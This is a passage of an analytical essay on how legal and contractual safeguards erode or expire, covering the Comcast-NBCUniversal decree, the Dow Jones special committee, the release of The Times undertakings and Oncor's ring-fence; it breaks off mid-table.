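Comcast, the largest American cable company, took control of the television and film company NBCUniversal in January 2011. The danger was that Comcast would withhold NBCUniversal's channels from competing distributors, or treat other companies' channels badly on its cable systems. The Justice Department's decree required Comcast to license programmes to online video services and to give up its say in running the streaming service Hulu. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates cable television, added its own conditions, including arbitration for distributors that could not agree with Comcast on a price for its channels. Both sets of terms ran for seven years.

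Under one FCC condition, if Comcast grouped news channels in a "neighborhood" of its line-up, it had to include independent ones. Bloomberg, whose business channel competed with NBCUniversal's CNBC, complained in June 2011 that Comcast had left the channel out of such groups. Comcast replied that the small clusters Bloomberg pointed to were not neighborhoods. FCC staff ruled in May 2012 that four news channels within five adjacent positions counted as a neighborhood, and the full Commission upheld the main findings in September 2013.

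The dispute over that one word lasted 27 months, almost a third of the 84 months the conditions were in force. Neither the FCC's conditions, which expired in January 2018, nor the Department's decree, which expired that September, was extended to make up for those months. Microsoft's decree, by contrast, had been extended because of the company's delays.

In November 2018 the American Cable Association, a trade group of smaller cable companies, asked the Department to investigate Comcast. Its members bought NBCUniversal's channels and competed with Comcast for subscribers, so they were well placed to notice bad treatment but also stood to gain from an investigation. Their request does not show that Comcast harmed anyone after the terms expired, but a lack of rulings against Comcast would not show that it behaved well either, because distributors had lost the special arbitration process and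 Bloomberg could no longer complain under the neighbourhood condition.

### Why protection weakens before the end date

A sunset is a date or event on which an obligation ends unless someone acts to extend it. The company under the obligation can benefit from a fixed end date long before it arrives. While the company argues over a definition or corrects a document, its rivals go without the promised benefit, and they never get that time back. This can happen even if the company doesn't plan it. Microsoft seems to have badly underestimated the work, and its rivals still lost years of the benefit.

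As the end date approaches, the overseer also has less reason to challenge violations. Suppose a challenge costs 10 units and a certain win would prevent 3 units of harm in each remaining year. The challenge is worth bringing with five years left, when it would prevent 15 units of harm, but not with three years left, when it would prevent 9. If a ruling takes two years, as Bloomberg's did, the overseer needs at least five years and four months left when it brings the challenge. Under a seven-year decree, only violations that begin in the first twenty months would then be worth challenging. Damages for past harm would change this calculation, and so would claims that survive the decree's expiry, like those in Live Nation's amended terms.

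Oversight can also weaken for good reasons. Microsoft's technical committee planned to stop looking for new faults towards the end of the last extension so that it could resolve those it had already found. The plaintiffs agreed that they would have no reason to review a version of Windows due for release after the decree expired. Both decisions made sense, but they ended scrutiny of new work before the decree itself ended. A company with a product nearly ready could avoid review by delaying its release for a few months.

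Finally, whoever wants the protection to continue has to act. The states had to file motions, survey licensees and answer several rounds of questions from the judge, with opposition from both Microsoft and the Department, which had brought the case with them. The judge had to keep the terms in force for three months while deciding whether to extend them. If the states had done nothing, the terms would have expired without anyone deciding that they were no longer needed. Microsoft's 2006 promise not to oppose an extension reduced this burden, but the plaintiffs still had to request one.

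### The case for letting decrees end

Some decrees last too long. In April 2018 the Justice Department began a programme to end old antitrust judgments, of which nearly 1,300 were still in force. Most had no end date, because the Department did not routinely include one until 1979. Companies remained bound by rules written for products and markets that no longer existed, and had to go to court to have those rules lifted.

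The best-known judgments to be terminated were the Paramount decrees, which since the late 1940s had restricted how the big film studios dealt with cinemas. A court ended them in 2020 but kept two of the bans for another two years, including the one on making cinemas take films in bundles, so that the industry could adjust. A weakness of reviewing old decrees in bulk is that neither a ban that still deters a company nor one that nobody needs produces complaints, so an agency has to study the market to tell them apart.

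The U.S. Department of Justice's *Merger Remedies Manual* (2020), which the Department withdrew in 2022, says that the longer a rule on conduct lasts, the less likely it is to fit the market, and that it may stop a company from responding efficiently to change. But the manual also warns that a temporary rule cannot cure a lasting harm. A merger changes a company's incentives indefinitely, and Comcast had the same reasons to favour its own channels after the decree expired as before.

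Oversight also costs money and discourages companies from settling. Hundreds of people worked on Microsoft's documents for years. Microsoft, Visa and the timber company Weyerhaeuser told the court that companies would be less willing to settle if plaintiffs could extend a decree beyond its negotiated term. Microsoft added that companies would stop doing more than their decrees required. The judge, following *Rufo*, replied that parties who sign a decree know a court may change it, but she took the worry seriously enough to stress how unusual the case was. A company that expects a five-year promise to become permanent will offer less at the start, and it may prefer to go to trial.

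The most principled objection is that old agreements let past officials control present ones. The Supreme Court gave this objection great weight in *Horne v. Flores* (2009), a dispute over how Arizona taught children learning English. A federal court had found the state's funding inadequate in 2000, and later judges refused the state relief from that judgment, largely because it had not raised the money as ordered. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that they should also have asked whether Arizona was now obeying the law by other means, such as better teaching methods and school management. The Court said continued enforcement is improper once a state has put a "durable remedy" in place. It also noted that officials sometimes consent to decrees that require more than the law does, and so bind successors whom voters may have elected to do something else.

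Under *Rufo*, a court considers what has changed since the decree, while under *Horne* it puts more weight on whether the decree's purpose has been achieved. Companies have no voters, so the democratic argument is weaker when a company asks to be released. It still applies to the regulator's side, because an enforcer elected or appointed today may reasonably disagree with the priorities of one who left office fifteen years ago. The reasoning in *Horne* for ending a decree that has achieved its purpose is an equally good argument for continuing one that hasn't, and that argument succeeded against Microsoft in 2008.

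### Salop's proposal for a scheduled review

The economist Steven Salop has proposed writing that second argument into merger decrees. Each decree would state that its goal is to preserve the competition that would have existed without the merger. If the terms failed to achieve that, the agency could ask a court for more relief without showing that the company had violated them. Companies can already ask to be released from a decree when markets change, and Salop's clause would give the agency a matching right to ask for more.

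The company would send the agency a limited set of figures each year, such as prices, profit margins, quantities and market shares. The agency would typically review the merger once, three or four years after it took place. The agency would have to persuade the court that the remedy had failed, while the company, which knows its own business best, would have to produce evidence. The court could order further asset sales, make the company license technology, take away excess profits or, as a last resort, order supervision of prices.

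Salop's main argument is that customers currently bear the risk that a remedy will fail, so the merging companies have little reason to offer a good one. He cites the economist John Kwoka, who found that prices rose by an average of 7.71% after mergers that the agencies had challenged, and by 12.81% where the remedy governed conduct. The second figure may partly reflect harder cases, but neither is evidence that decrees reliably protect customers.

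A review of this kind would suit erosion because it doesn't require a breach, and the yearly figures would provide a baseline. It would also have helped the states in the Microsoft case if it had covered monopoly decrees as well as mergers. The states complained in 2007 that no licensee had built a general server product to compete with Windows and that no major computer maker had installed a rival browser. The judge held that neither fact justified an extension, partly because the decree set no benchmarks for success. If the decree had stated a goal with figures attached, she could have measured whether it was met.

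Salop acknowledges several objections. Reviews cost money, and a company that has replaced two factories with one cannot sell the old ones. An agency might wrongly blame the merger for price increases caused by higher costs or better products, and fear of that mistake could discourage useful investment. Salop thinks agencies and courts can tell these causes apart. A company might also hold its prices down until the review has passed, which would turn the review date into another sunset. He would allow a longer period or a second review if prices rose later because of the merger.

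The states wanted to extend the decree partly because the market had changed less than expected. Judge Kollar-Kotelly refused to extend it on that basis, because markets respond to many pressures unrelated to a decree, and such a test could keep a company under oversight forever. Salop's single review limits that danger, but each exception that lets the agency come back later makes it less certain when oversight will end.

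## The Wall Street Journal: an approval right avoided by a resignation

Government lawyers were responsible for enforcing the decrees against Live Nation, Microsoft and Comcast. The agreement that protects the top editors of *The Wall Street Journal* is a private contract, overseen by a five-person committee with no connection to any government agency.

Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation (News Corp.) bought Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal, in December 2007. The Bancroft family, which had controlled Dow Jones for a century, hesitated to sell because Murdoch had a reputation for interfering in his newsrooms. According to Schejter and Davidson's *and money is the answer for all things* (2008), News Corp. offered 67% more than Dow Jones's market value and accepted special conditions to protect the Journal's independence.

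Buyers often make promises like this, but few could be enforced in court. Judith Thoyer (2009), a deal lawyer and partner at Paul Weiss, gives the example of the brewer InBev, which promised to keep Anheuser-Busch's headquarters in St. Louis when it bought the company. Once such a deal closes, probably nobody has the right to sue over a broken promise. The Dow Jones agreement avoided this problem by creating a special committee that could go to court.

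### What the committee could do

The committee's members introduced themselves to the Journal's readers in *Meet the Editorial Committee* (Boccardi, Bray and colleagues, December 2007). The chairman was Thomas Bray, a former editorial page editor of *The Detroit News*. The other members had run the Associated Press, the Tribune newspapers, a business school and MIT's Media Lab.

News Corp. needed the committee's approval to hire or remove the Journal's managing editor (who ran its news coverage), its editorial page editor, and the managing editor of Dow Jones Newswires. These editors had sole power to hire and fire their staff, make news decisions, and divide up their departments' budgets. If News Corp. interfered, the editors could appeal to the committee, whose rulings were final and binding.

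The committee chose its own successors, and News Corp. could not unreasonably withhold its approval of them. The committee also had access to company records and could hire experts at News Corp.'s expense. It could publish its findings in the Journal and sue to enforce its decisions, a right Thoyer considered the key to the whole arrangement. Mark Fitzgerald of the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* thought the committee's powers amounted to writing a report, according to Adweek's *WSJ Editorial Review Committee A '98 Pound Weakling'?*, but this underrates the right to sue.

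News Corp. kept the right to make business decisions, set the overall budget and decide the broad policies governing each publication's content. The members wrote that they did not see themselves as "a barrier to change". They therefore had to judge when a change of policy became interference with an editor. An order to run shorter stories, for example, could look like either.

### A clause on indirect removal

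A company that cannot dismiss an editor can make the job so unpleasant that the editor leaves. The drafters anticipated this and extended the committee's power over removals to material changes in an editor's terms of employment "that could give rise to constructive termination". Constructive termination is a resignation that the law treats as a dismissal because the employer made the job so much worse. Dean Starkman, a critic at the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) who had once worked under the Journal's managing editor, quotes the agreement's terms in *The WSJ's Little Committee That Failed…* (2008).

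The clause listed a material cut in pay, a move of the editor's main workplace and a material change in duties or responsibilities. It added "and the like" so that the company could not avoid the clause by using a method it didn't list. A separate item required approval for changes to the editors' "authority, reporting relationship and consultation rights".

This was an early and fairly strong anti-circumvention clause. It depended on what happened to the editor's job, so the committee didn't have to prove a motive, unlike the Justice Department when Live Nation moved concerts away from a venue. It covered changes that "could" lead to constructive termination, so the committee could act while the editor was still in the job. The item on authority was broader still because it omitted the word "material".

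But "material" left room for small changes to other things the clause covered, such as a series of modest pay cuts. The quoted terms didn't set a baseline or require anyone to add the cuts together.

The reporting line was a bigger weakness, and it was visible before the sale. In July, the Los Angeles Times (2007) pointed out that the protected editors would report to a publisher whom News Corp. had picked. If that publisher started to run the newsroom, the managing editor's authority would change even if the editor's title, salary, office and superior stayed the same. The company would need approval for that change, but somebody would first have to notice it and object.

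### How Marcus Brauchli left

Marcus Brauchli became managing editor shortly before News Corp. made its bid in 2007, and was among the editors who advised the Bancrofts on preserving the paper's independence. When the sale closed, Murdoch brought in Robert Thomson, editor of *The Times* of London, as the Journal's publisher. Starkman writes in CJR's *Brauchli's Baggage* (2008) that Thomson moved into the newsroom and "essentially took over". Mail & Guardian's *Murdoch tightens control of Journal* (2008) reports that journalists at the paper also said Thomson was effectively overseeing the newsroom.

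At the committee's regular quarterly meeting in February 2008, Brauchli reported no problems. In April, Thomson and Leslie Hinton, the News Corp. executive who now ran Dow Jones, told Brauchli that it might be better to have their own person running the paper. Brauchli resigned about ten days later, on 22 April, according to a report by the Journal's Steve Stecklow quoted on Talking Biz News, a business journalism site. The committee members had learned of it only the day before, when Murdoch telephoned each of them.

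At first the committee said only that it had questioned Brauchli, who assured it that his departure had nothing to do with the paper's integrity. A week later it published a more critical chronology. Its members felt that learning of the matter afterwards "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement", but saw no practical way to "unresign" him. CJR's *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008) also quotes Brauchli's reply that "it was not our view" that he had to report a voluntary resignation to the committee. Starkman found "our" chilling because it suggested that the editor now spoke for the company.

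News Corp. then nominated Thomson to replace Brauchli. The committee approved him unanimously on 20 May, four weeks after the resignation. It was satisfied that the affair had not involved editorial integrity. According to WARC, a marketing news service, the committee called the process, in which Thomson and Hinton had both taken part, "unacceptable", but called Thomson an "excellent choice".

Dow Jones and News Corp. executives apologized for not telling the committee sooner, according to Talking Biz News' *Thomson named WSJ ME and editor in chief of Dow Jones* (2008). But Hinton said the company believed it had acted "in accordance with the agreement" and had not meant to subvert the committee's role, in a statement quoted in Talking Biz News' *Parsing the WSJ announcement* (2008).

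### Whether the clause failed or the committee declined to use it

Bray argued in his defence that the agreement did not mention resignations. He said Brauchli had agreed to leave without coming to the committee, which "put us in a very difficult spot" (Bell, *Requiem for a newspaper*). The Journal itself reported that the committee's power covered appointments and firings "but not resignations" (quoted in Kirwan, 2008, *Murdoch's "zombie garbage men" go on the rampage*).

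That reading is hard to reconcile with the clause on constructive termination, a doctrine that exists because employers can pressure people into resigning. If a resignation always put an editor's departure outside the committee's authority, the clause would not protect editors who were pressured into resigning. The media-law scholar Jane Kirtley questioned whether this resignation was voluntary, according to Talking Biz News' *Bercovici* (2008).

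The company could argue that Brauchli had no claim for constructive termination because he left under a negotiated settlement. Starkman acknowledged that the wording allowed this argument, but he thought the changes to Brauchli's job easily met the standard anyway. He also argued that the committee owed its duties to the newspaper and its readers, so Brauchli's consent could not release it from those duties.

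The two sides disagreed about what the agreement was for. Brauchli told his staff that it was designed to block commercial or political interference, and that the new owners had scrupulously avoided imposing their views on coverage. By that account, the only thing that had gone wrong was the lack of notice. Starkman replied that the document contained no broad statement of purpose and simply gave the committee a veto over changes to the editors' authority. But Schejter and Davidson quote a passage about preserving "integrity, editorial independence and freedom from bias", which looks very much like a statement of purpose. The passage supports Brauchli's emphasis on bias, but it also lists editorial independence, and an editor has little of that if the publisher runs the newsroom.

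The committee's best opportunity to act came before April. Thomson's appointment was public, the members could demand records and hire investigators, and any change to the managing editor's authority needed their approval. Talking Biz News' *Overseeing the WSJ's editorial integrity* (2008) excerpts an interview Bray later gave to *New York* magazine. When asked whether Thomson's role as publisher had been a way around the committee, Bray answered, "Potentially, yes." But he added that Thomson's job covered other publications outside the agreement, such as *Barron's*, and that Dow Jones publishers had always had some influence on the news. His point about a publisher's ordinary influence is fair, but it doesn't explain why the committee failed to find out whether Thomson's influence had gone further.

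By the time Murdoch telephoned, the committee had fewer options, because a court was very unlikely to order an unwilling editor back to work. But the members could still refuse to approve Thomson. This was their strongest power, because News Corp. could not fill the post without their approval. When the *New York* interviewer suggested that they had merely signed off on a fait accompli, Bray said that this "did trouble us", but that they had to weigh it against Thomson's long record as an editor.

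Refusing a well-qualified candidate to punish his employer would have been harsh and would have prolonged the uncertainty in the newsroom. News Corp. could also have nominated another loyal executive with a weaker record. But approval gave the company the result it had wanted in April in exchange for an apology and some new terms, so it did little to discourage the company from trying the same thing again. The committee could have used the original wording to challenge Thomson's role over the winter, but it didn't. The lack of a notice rule explains why the members were surprised in April, but not why they had been inactive since December.

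Some critics thought the members were too comfortable to fight. Each received $100,000 a year plus expenses, and a nonprofit that one of them ran had received $2.5 million from News Corp. Jack Shafer of *Slate* wanted to abolish the committee, according to Talking Biz News' *Shafer* (2008). Sceptics had a precedent in mind, because Murdoch's London papers already had independent directors with a similar role. None of this proves that money influenced the decision to approve Thomson, but the committee answered to no outside body if it chose not to act.

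### When the protected person accepts a settlement

The drafters expected a wronged editor to complain. Brauchli instead left with a payment of between $3 million and $5 million, according to press reports cited by Starkman. Bell says he also signed a promise not to disparage the company. He was therefore a poor witness on whether anyone had interfered with the paper, although the committee had relied on his assurance from the start.

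His choice is easy to understand. Suppose control of the newsroom is worth 20 units to the owner, while the editor's independence is worth 5 to the editor and 100 to the staff and readers. If the owner pays the editor 10 to leave, the owner gains 10 and the editor gains 5, but the staff and readers lose 100. The editor would have to turn down money to protect people who cannot compensate him. The reported sum was small for News Corp., less than 0.1% of the $5.2 billion it paid for Dow Jones.

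Live Nation's venues kept quiet because they feared losing concerts, and a paid settlement can produce the same silence without any threat. An overseer can solve this problem only if it has the right to object without the protected person's consent. The Dow Jones committee seems to have had that right over changes to an editor's authority, but it waited for the editor to raise the matter.

The problem grew worse after Thomson's appointment. In CJR's *WSJ's Committee of the Absurd* (2008), Starkman argued that Thomson, as Murdoch's protégé, would never complain to the committee about Murdoch, so any complaint would have to come from the staff. He wanted a formal, confidential channel for reporters and editors. Bray replied to concerns of this kind that anybody could approach the committee, even though the agreement technically covered only three editors. For a reporter, an informal invitation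 is much riskier than a channel that guarantees confidentiality.

### The amended agreement and the committee today

In May 2008 the committee reported that News Corp. had agreed to several amendments, which Talking Biz News quotes. The agreement now covered the people who made the key news and editorial decisions "whatever their titles". The company also had to give timely notice of potential changes and obtain approval before taking any action that might lead to the removal of the Journal's top editors.

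These terms would have applied to the events of that spring. The first would have let the committee treat Thomson as a protected editor once he began running the newsroom as publisher, and insist on approving him. The second would have required Thomson and Hinton to get approval before suggesting to Brauchli that they wanted their own person. The amendments still depend on the company to come forward, because a hint in a private conversation leaves no record unless the editor reports it.

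Later appointments went more smoothly. In 2012 Thomson told the committee early that he wanted Gerard Baker to succeed him, and consultation began several weeks before the announcement (Dow Jones Special Committee, 2012). In 2022 the committee unanimously approved Emma Tucker (Fox Business, *Emma Tucker named new editor of The Wall Street Journal*). Neither appointment shows what the committee would do if the company again pushed an editor out.

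The committee has sometimes criticized the paper in public. In 2011 it examined the Journal's coverage of the phone-hacking scandal at the *News of the World*, another Murdoch newspaper. It found no evidence of wrongdoing at the Journal but said the paper had been slow to pursue the story, according to *Special committee defends Wall Street Journal* (2011). It also criticized an interview that let Murdoch give his side without tougher questions.

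Bray retired after 18 years as chairman. Lawrence Ingrassia, a former senior editor at the Journal and *The New York Times*, succeeded him, and the members elected Melanie Kirkpatrick, formerly of the Journal's opinion section, to the vacant seat. *Dow Jones Special Committee taps new member* (Roush, 2025) notes that members serve five-year terms and can stand again. One of them, Louis Boccardi, has served since 2007. When the Dow Jones Special Committee announced Kirkpatrick's election, it mentioned its approval right over only two appointments, the Journal's editor-in-chief and its editorial page editor. The members had described their power over a third appointment, the Newswires editor, as applying "under its current structure". In 2008 the company changed that structure, as the original agreement allowed, by placing the Newswires editor under the Journal's managing editor. Another 2008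 amendment let the Newswires editor keep appealing to the committee, but only over ethical disputes.

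## The Times and The Sunday Times: conditions relaxed in 2019 and released in 2022

A quarter of a century before the Dow Jones committee, Rupert Murdoch's London papers had a similar arrangement. Six independent directors protected the editors of *The Times* and *The Sunday Times*. The directors' powers came from the British government, so only a minister could remove those powers. A minister removed them in 2022 at the company's request, with the support of both editors and the directors.

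### The 1981 conditions

Murdoch's company, now called News UK, already owned *The Sun* and the *News of the World* when it bid for the two papers. The trade secretary could have asked the Monopolies and Mergers Commission to investigate, but he was satisfied that neither paper was viable as a going concern and that the case was urgent. He therefore consented on 27 January 1981, four days after receiving the application.

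The consent came with conditions, which News UK's *Application pursuant to paragraph 62 of Schedule 18 to the Communications Act* of January 2019 reproduces in full. The two papers had to remain separate. Each editor controlled their own paper's political comment, and the company could not restrain an editor from reporting news that conflicted with the owner's opinions or interests. Only the editor, or someone the editor chose, could give journalists instructions. The editor also hired and dismissed journalists, within an annual budget that the company set.

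Six independent national directors sat on the board of the papers' holding company. News UK needed the approval of a majority of them to appoint or dismiss either editor, or to sell either paper. They also made the final decision in disputes between the editors and the company. No one could join or leave the group without the approval of a majority of its members, so Murdoch could not fill it with allies. The company had to write these rules into its articles of association (its internal rulebook) and could not change them in any way that might affect the protections without the minister's written consent.

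The conditions still had gaps. They covered dismissals but, unlike the later Dow Jones agreement, did not mention changes to an editor's job that might force a resignation. The directors also had no duty to look for interference. Thirty-eight years later, the culture department (DCMS) listed these weaknesses in its *Notice of consultation on the proposed undertakings given by News Corp UK* (2019): the directors did not have to meet the editors, report to anyone or even be independent of News UK, and they could serve for life.

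### How the directors used their powers

The gap over resignations mattered within about a year. Murdoch moved Harold Evans from editing *The Sunday Times* to editing *The Times* in 1981, and Evans resigned in March 1982 after Murdoch asked him to go. Because Evans resigned, the company did not have to ask the overseers to approve a dismissal. The same was true when Marcus Brauchli resigned from *The Wall Street Journal* 26 years later. In his memoir *Good Times, Bad Times* (1983), Evans accused Murdoch of breaking the guarantees. Murdoch disputed his account.

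The directors were firmer after James Harding resigned as editor of *The Times* in December 2012. News UK wanted John Witherow to move there from *The Sunday Times* and Martin Ivens to replace him. The directors withheld their approval to be sure that the company was not "diluting the requirement for separate titles", according to *Application by News Corp UK and Ireland Limited to release the Undertakings* (2021), a report by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. After nine months they interviewed both men, received written assurances about compliance and approved the appointments.

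This was a more serious use of an approval right than the Dow Jones committee's four-week review of Robert Thomson. But Witherow and Ivens edited the papers as "acting" editors for those nine months, so the delay caused News UK little difficulty. The conditions had no rule on whether an acting editor needed approval.

Murdoch's own statements are the best evidence that the conditions restrained him. In 2007 he told a House of Lords committee that "the law" prevented him from instructing the editors of the two papers. In 2012 he told the Leveson Inquiry into the press that politicians who wanted his views only had to read the editorials in *The Sun*, which had no such conditions. Ofcom concluded that the directors had been "some constraint", though it could not know what would have happened without them.

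News UK told Ofcom that no dispute had reached the directors in ten years. This may be because Murdoch left the editors alone, or because the editors did not want to complain about a company whose chief executive appointed and managed them.

### Sharing journalists in return for stronger oversight

In January 2019 News UK asked to share journalists between the two papers, to the extent that both editors agreed. Average circulation of national dailies had fallen by 47% since 2003, and Ofcom estimated that newspapers gained only 15 pence in digital revenue for every £1 they lost in print. Most rivals had already combined their daily and Sunday newsrooms. News UK called its request a "modest variation" and said it was not seeking to relax the safeguards on editorial independence and did not envisage a single editor for both papers.

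The independent directors supported the change. In their letter, *Proposed variation of the conditions attached to the transfer of The Times* (Grabiner, Hogg and colleagues, 2018), they argued that it fitted the philosophy of the original conditions because the editors would decide how much to share. In 2013 the directors had delayed two appointments to protect the separation of the papers, but at least three of the six who signed the 2018 letter had joined the board since then.

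Jeremy Wright, the culture secretary, was willing to agree but wanted better oversight. The undertakings that replaced the conditions in July 2019 required the directors to meet each editor at least twice a year and to report annually to the minister and the CMA, the competition regulator. Directors could serve for no more than nine years, and a new definition of independence excluded members of the Murdoch family. Staff gained a way to report concerns, anonymously if they wished, and the directors could take legal advice at the company's expense. In its *Written statement to Parliament* (2019), DCMS promised to publish a version of each annual report.

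News UK's *Overview of changes to Undertakings, TNHL and TNL Articles* also lists a new clause on releasing the company if circumstances changed materially. The minister could already release the company under the Communications Act 2003, so the clause did not make release newly possible. Hacked Off, which campaigns for tougher press regulation, warned that a future minister could approve changes to the definition of an independent director without consulting the public, because the definition was in the company's articles.

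### The application for full release

News UK applied for release from all the undertakings on 1 February 2021, about eighteen months after they took effect. Its *Application to the Secretary of State for the Department for Digital, Culture* describes the 2019 change as "only a minor variation" and the separation of the papers as "fast becoming an artifice". The pandemic had reduced print circulation by an estimated 20%, and News UK was the only national publisher under such restrictions. The company also wanted to end the safeguards on independence that it had left alone in 2019. It called the rule on editorial control "redundant", arguing that an owner who interfered would drive away readers and advertisers.

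Witherow and Emma Tucker, who by then edited *The Sunday Times*, wrote in support. Likierman also wrote in support on behalf of the independent directors (*Letters from Editors and INDs*), saying that the undertakings were "no longer relevant" and that the editors' contracts were the best place to protect the editors' independence.

The CMA's *Advice to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2021) found that keeping the papers separate prevented savings that could materially improve the publisher's finances. It also found that the duties on independence, such as paying for the directors, cost little and did not seem to affect the publisher's ability to respond to the market.

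Ofcom, which advised on the public interest, accepted that releasing the conditions could give Murdoch more influence over the papers, and that the commercial reasons for accurate reporting did not necessarily protect editors' freedom of opinion. But it concluded that this was unlikely to harm the public interest, because readers had many other sources of news and the two papers accounted for only 0.69% of the news sources people reported using. Ofcom also thought that little variety would be lost if the papers merged, since both were on the centre right and had backed the same party at every general election since 2001.

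Nadine Dorries, by then culture secretary, announced in November 2021 that she intended to release News UK from the undertakings, and did so on 10 February 2022. The original conditions had lasted 38 years. Their replacements lasted two and a half, long enough for only two annual reports. In March 2022, 17 directors of the holding company resigned, including the independent ones. Tobitt (2022), in *Director purge at Times and Sunday Times after Murdoch's legal undertakings end*, reports that only the chief executive and the chief financial officer remained.

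### Did the first relaxation lead to the second?

There was a good case for letting the papers merge more of their work. The market had changed a great deal since 1981, and a rule meant to preserve two newspapers could have left both short of money. Restricting one owner is also hard to justify when others are free to influence their own papers. The public showed little interest. Only six people and groups responded in the summer of 2021. Five of them opposed release, including the Media Reform Coalition, which said that newspapers could lose circulation without losing influence. Nobody responded to the final consultation, according to DCMS's *Notice of release from undertakings* (2022).

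The opposing argument is that the 2019 change made the next one easier. By August 2021, News UK had merged 11 desks, such as sport, travel and money, and ten remained separate, five at each paper. Release might therefore combine ten desks measured against 2021, but at least 21 measured against 1981. The merged desks also showed how much money sharing could save, and the CMA considered those savings alongside News UK's estimate of what it could gain by merging the rest.

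The documents support part of this argument, showing that the 2019 relaxation supplied evidence for the 2022 release and left less separation between the papers to defend. They do not show that News UK planned both steps in 2019, and the pandemic gave it a new reason to ask for more. Wright's stronger oversight rules also don't fit a pattern of steady erosion well. The government kept the original baseline in view by asking the CMA to consider changes since 1981 as well as since 2019. The CMA did note that circulation had been falling since the 1950s, which might have counted against the request in an American court, because those courts ordinarily give no relief for a change the parties expected.

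The separation rule would probably have ended eventually, but its costs do not explain why the independence rules ended with it. Suppose separation costs the company 20 units and benefits the public by 5, while independence costs 1 and benefits the public by 8. Ending both saves 21 and loses 13, a net gain of 8, so it looks worthwhile. But ending only separation saves 20 and loses 5, a net gain of 15. A minister who considers the two as a package can miss this better option.

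Ofcom pointed out that Dorries could keep some safeguards by varying the undertakings. Neither her provisional decision (DCMS's *News Corp UK and Ireland Limited*) nor her final statement (DCMS's *Media Update*, 2022) explained why she did not. The provisional decision mentioned that the independence duties cost little. The final statement left this out and told Parliament that, according to the CMA, release "would have a significantly positive impact" on News UK's finances. The CMA had written only that savings from merging desks "could" have such an effect.

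Officials had also changed how they judged free expression. Government guidance from 2004, which Ofcom quoted, focused on whether a newspaper merger would affect editors' freedom from interference by the owner. Ofcom based its conclusion mainly on whether any owner had too much influence over the country. Both concerns are reasonable, but a growing supply of news elsewhere addresses only the second, because it doesn't protect an editor whose owner wants a story dropped. The papers' similar politics could mean either that separate editors added little or that the conditions had failed to keep the papers distinct.

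### Consent from everyone with a formal role

A notice clause would not have helped here, because News UK made its requests openly and everyone with a formal role agreed to them. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the editors worked for the company making the requests and the directors were likely to supply the first members of a replacement committee, work for which News UK told the CMA they would need payment. This does not show that their advice was dishonest, and their concern about the papers' finances was reasonable. But the conditions also protected readers and junior journalists, who could only respond to consultations.

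News UK proposed writing the guarantees of independence into the editors' contracts and setting up a committee to settle disputes about them. The table compares that committee with the directors as they stood after 2019.

| | Independent national directors | Committee News UK proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The company, with the approval of a majority of the existing independent directors | The company, though the editors can veto its choices |
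| Size | Six | At least three |
| Appointing an editor | A majority must approve | No role, except in a dispute over a dismissal |
| Dismissing an editor | A majority must approve | Can rule if the editor complains that the dismissal is linked to a restriction on editorial independence |
| Other disputes with the company | Binding decision | Binding decision, on editorial independence only |
| Monitoring | Meetings with each editor twice a year and an annual report to the minister | No report to the minister, and possibly no meetings without a dispute |
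| Who can abolish it | The minister | News UK |

The committee's rulings would bind the company, and News UK promised contractual safeguards for its independence. These would help an editor who was willing to fight. But the directors could stop an unsuitable appointment without waiting for a complaint, while the committee would depend on a complaint from an editor who had already lost the owner's support. Ofcom noted that only the editor could sue over a breach of the contract, and that the public might never hear of it. An editor could therefore accept a settlement and leave quietly, as Brauchli did. Ofcom also warned that nothing would stop News UK from changing the contracts or dissolving the committee. Even if a serving editor refused to give up the guarantees, the company could leave them out of the next editor's contract.

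Later in 2022, Tucker left *The Sunday Times* to edit *The Wall Street Journal*, where the Dow Jones committee had to approve her appointment. The undertakings no longer gave anyone outside the company a right to approve her successor at *The Sunday Times*.

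## Oncor: a utility kept financially separate from its owners

News UK asked a minister to release it from its promises, and the minister agreed. In 2016, a company that wanted to buy Oncor, the largest electric utility in Texas, made a similar request. It asked the state's regulators to lift two protections that kept Oncor independent of its owner. The regulators refused, the sale collapsed, and the next buyer accepted the protections.

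Oncor owns the poles and wires that carry electricity to about 10 million Texans. Its customers can't choose another network, so the Public Utility Commission of Texas decides how much Oncor may charge. The two protections were part of a ring-fence, a set of legal and financial separations that protect a subsidiary from its parent's debts and decisions.

### How a parent can weaken a utility

A utility's customers pay every month whatever happens to its parent company, so a parent in debt may look to the utility for cash. The parent can take slightly larger dividends, have the utility borrow on its behalf, or sell the utility overpriced services through an affiliate (another company in the same group). It can also have the utility delay tree-trimming and new transformers, which saves money immediately but causes power cuts years later.

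Suppose a utility has assets of 100 units, funded by 60 of debt and 40 of its owners' money. Each year it earns 4 units, pays dividends of 6 and borrows 2 to cover the difference. After five years it has 70 units of debt and 30 of its owners' money. No single dividend looks reckless, but together they have cut the owners' money, which protects lenders from losses, by a quarter. Lenders will want higher interest, and customers may end up paying it.

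Congress had tried to stop such practices with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, after large utility groups built on borrowed money collapsed in the Depression. The Act barred utilities from lending to their parent holding companies and put many affiliate contracts under federal supervision. It also confined most holding companies to a single connected system, which kept out many buyers from other industries. Congress repealed the Act in 2005, effective February 2006. Federal regulators kept some powers over mergers and access to companies' books, but much of the job of protecting utilities from their parents now fell to the states. Some states already had experience. Oregon had attached conditions to Enron's purchase of Portland General Electric in 1997, and the utility stayed out of Enron's 2001 bankruptcy.

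### The 2007 buyout and its ring-fence

A year after the repeal took effect, a group led by the private equity firms KKR and TPG agreed to buy TXU, Oncor's parent, for $45 billion, much of it borrowed. Texas legislators considered a bill to split TXU into four companies and stop it from shifting debt onto the wires business. The bill died on a procedural motion, as its sponsor complained in Phil King's *Bill Lowering Electric Rates and Protecting Consumers Lost* (2007).

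The Texas Legislature instead passed a shorter law, *An Act relating to the securitization of the nonbypassable delivery rates*, known as House Bill 624. The law required the commission's approval before anyone took control of an electric utility. It exempted the TXU buyout, which was already under way, but let the commission enforce promises the buyers had made. The commission later decided that it could enforce only promises directly related to the utility, which excluded some on King's list, such as building fewer coal plants.

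The buyout closed in October 2007, and six months later the Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted the promises in its *Order on Rehearing*. The table lists the order's main terms beside the small steps they were suited to block.

| What the parent might do | Terms of the 2008 order |
|---|---|
| Take out more than Oncor earns | Dividends from the buyout to the end of 2012 could not exceed net income over the same period |
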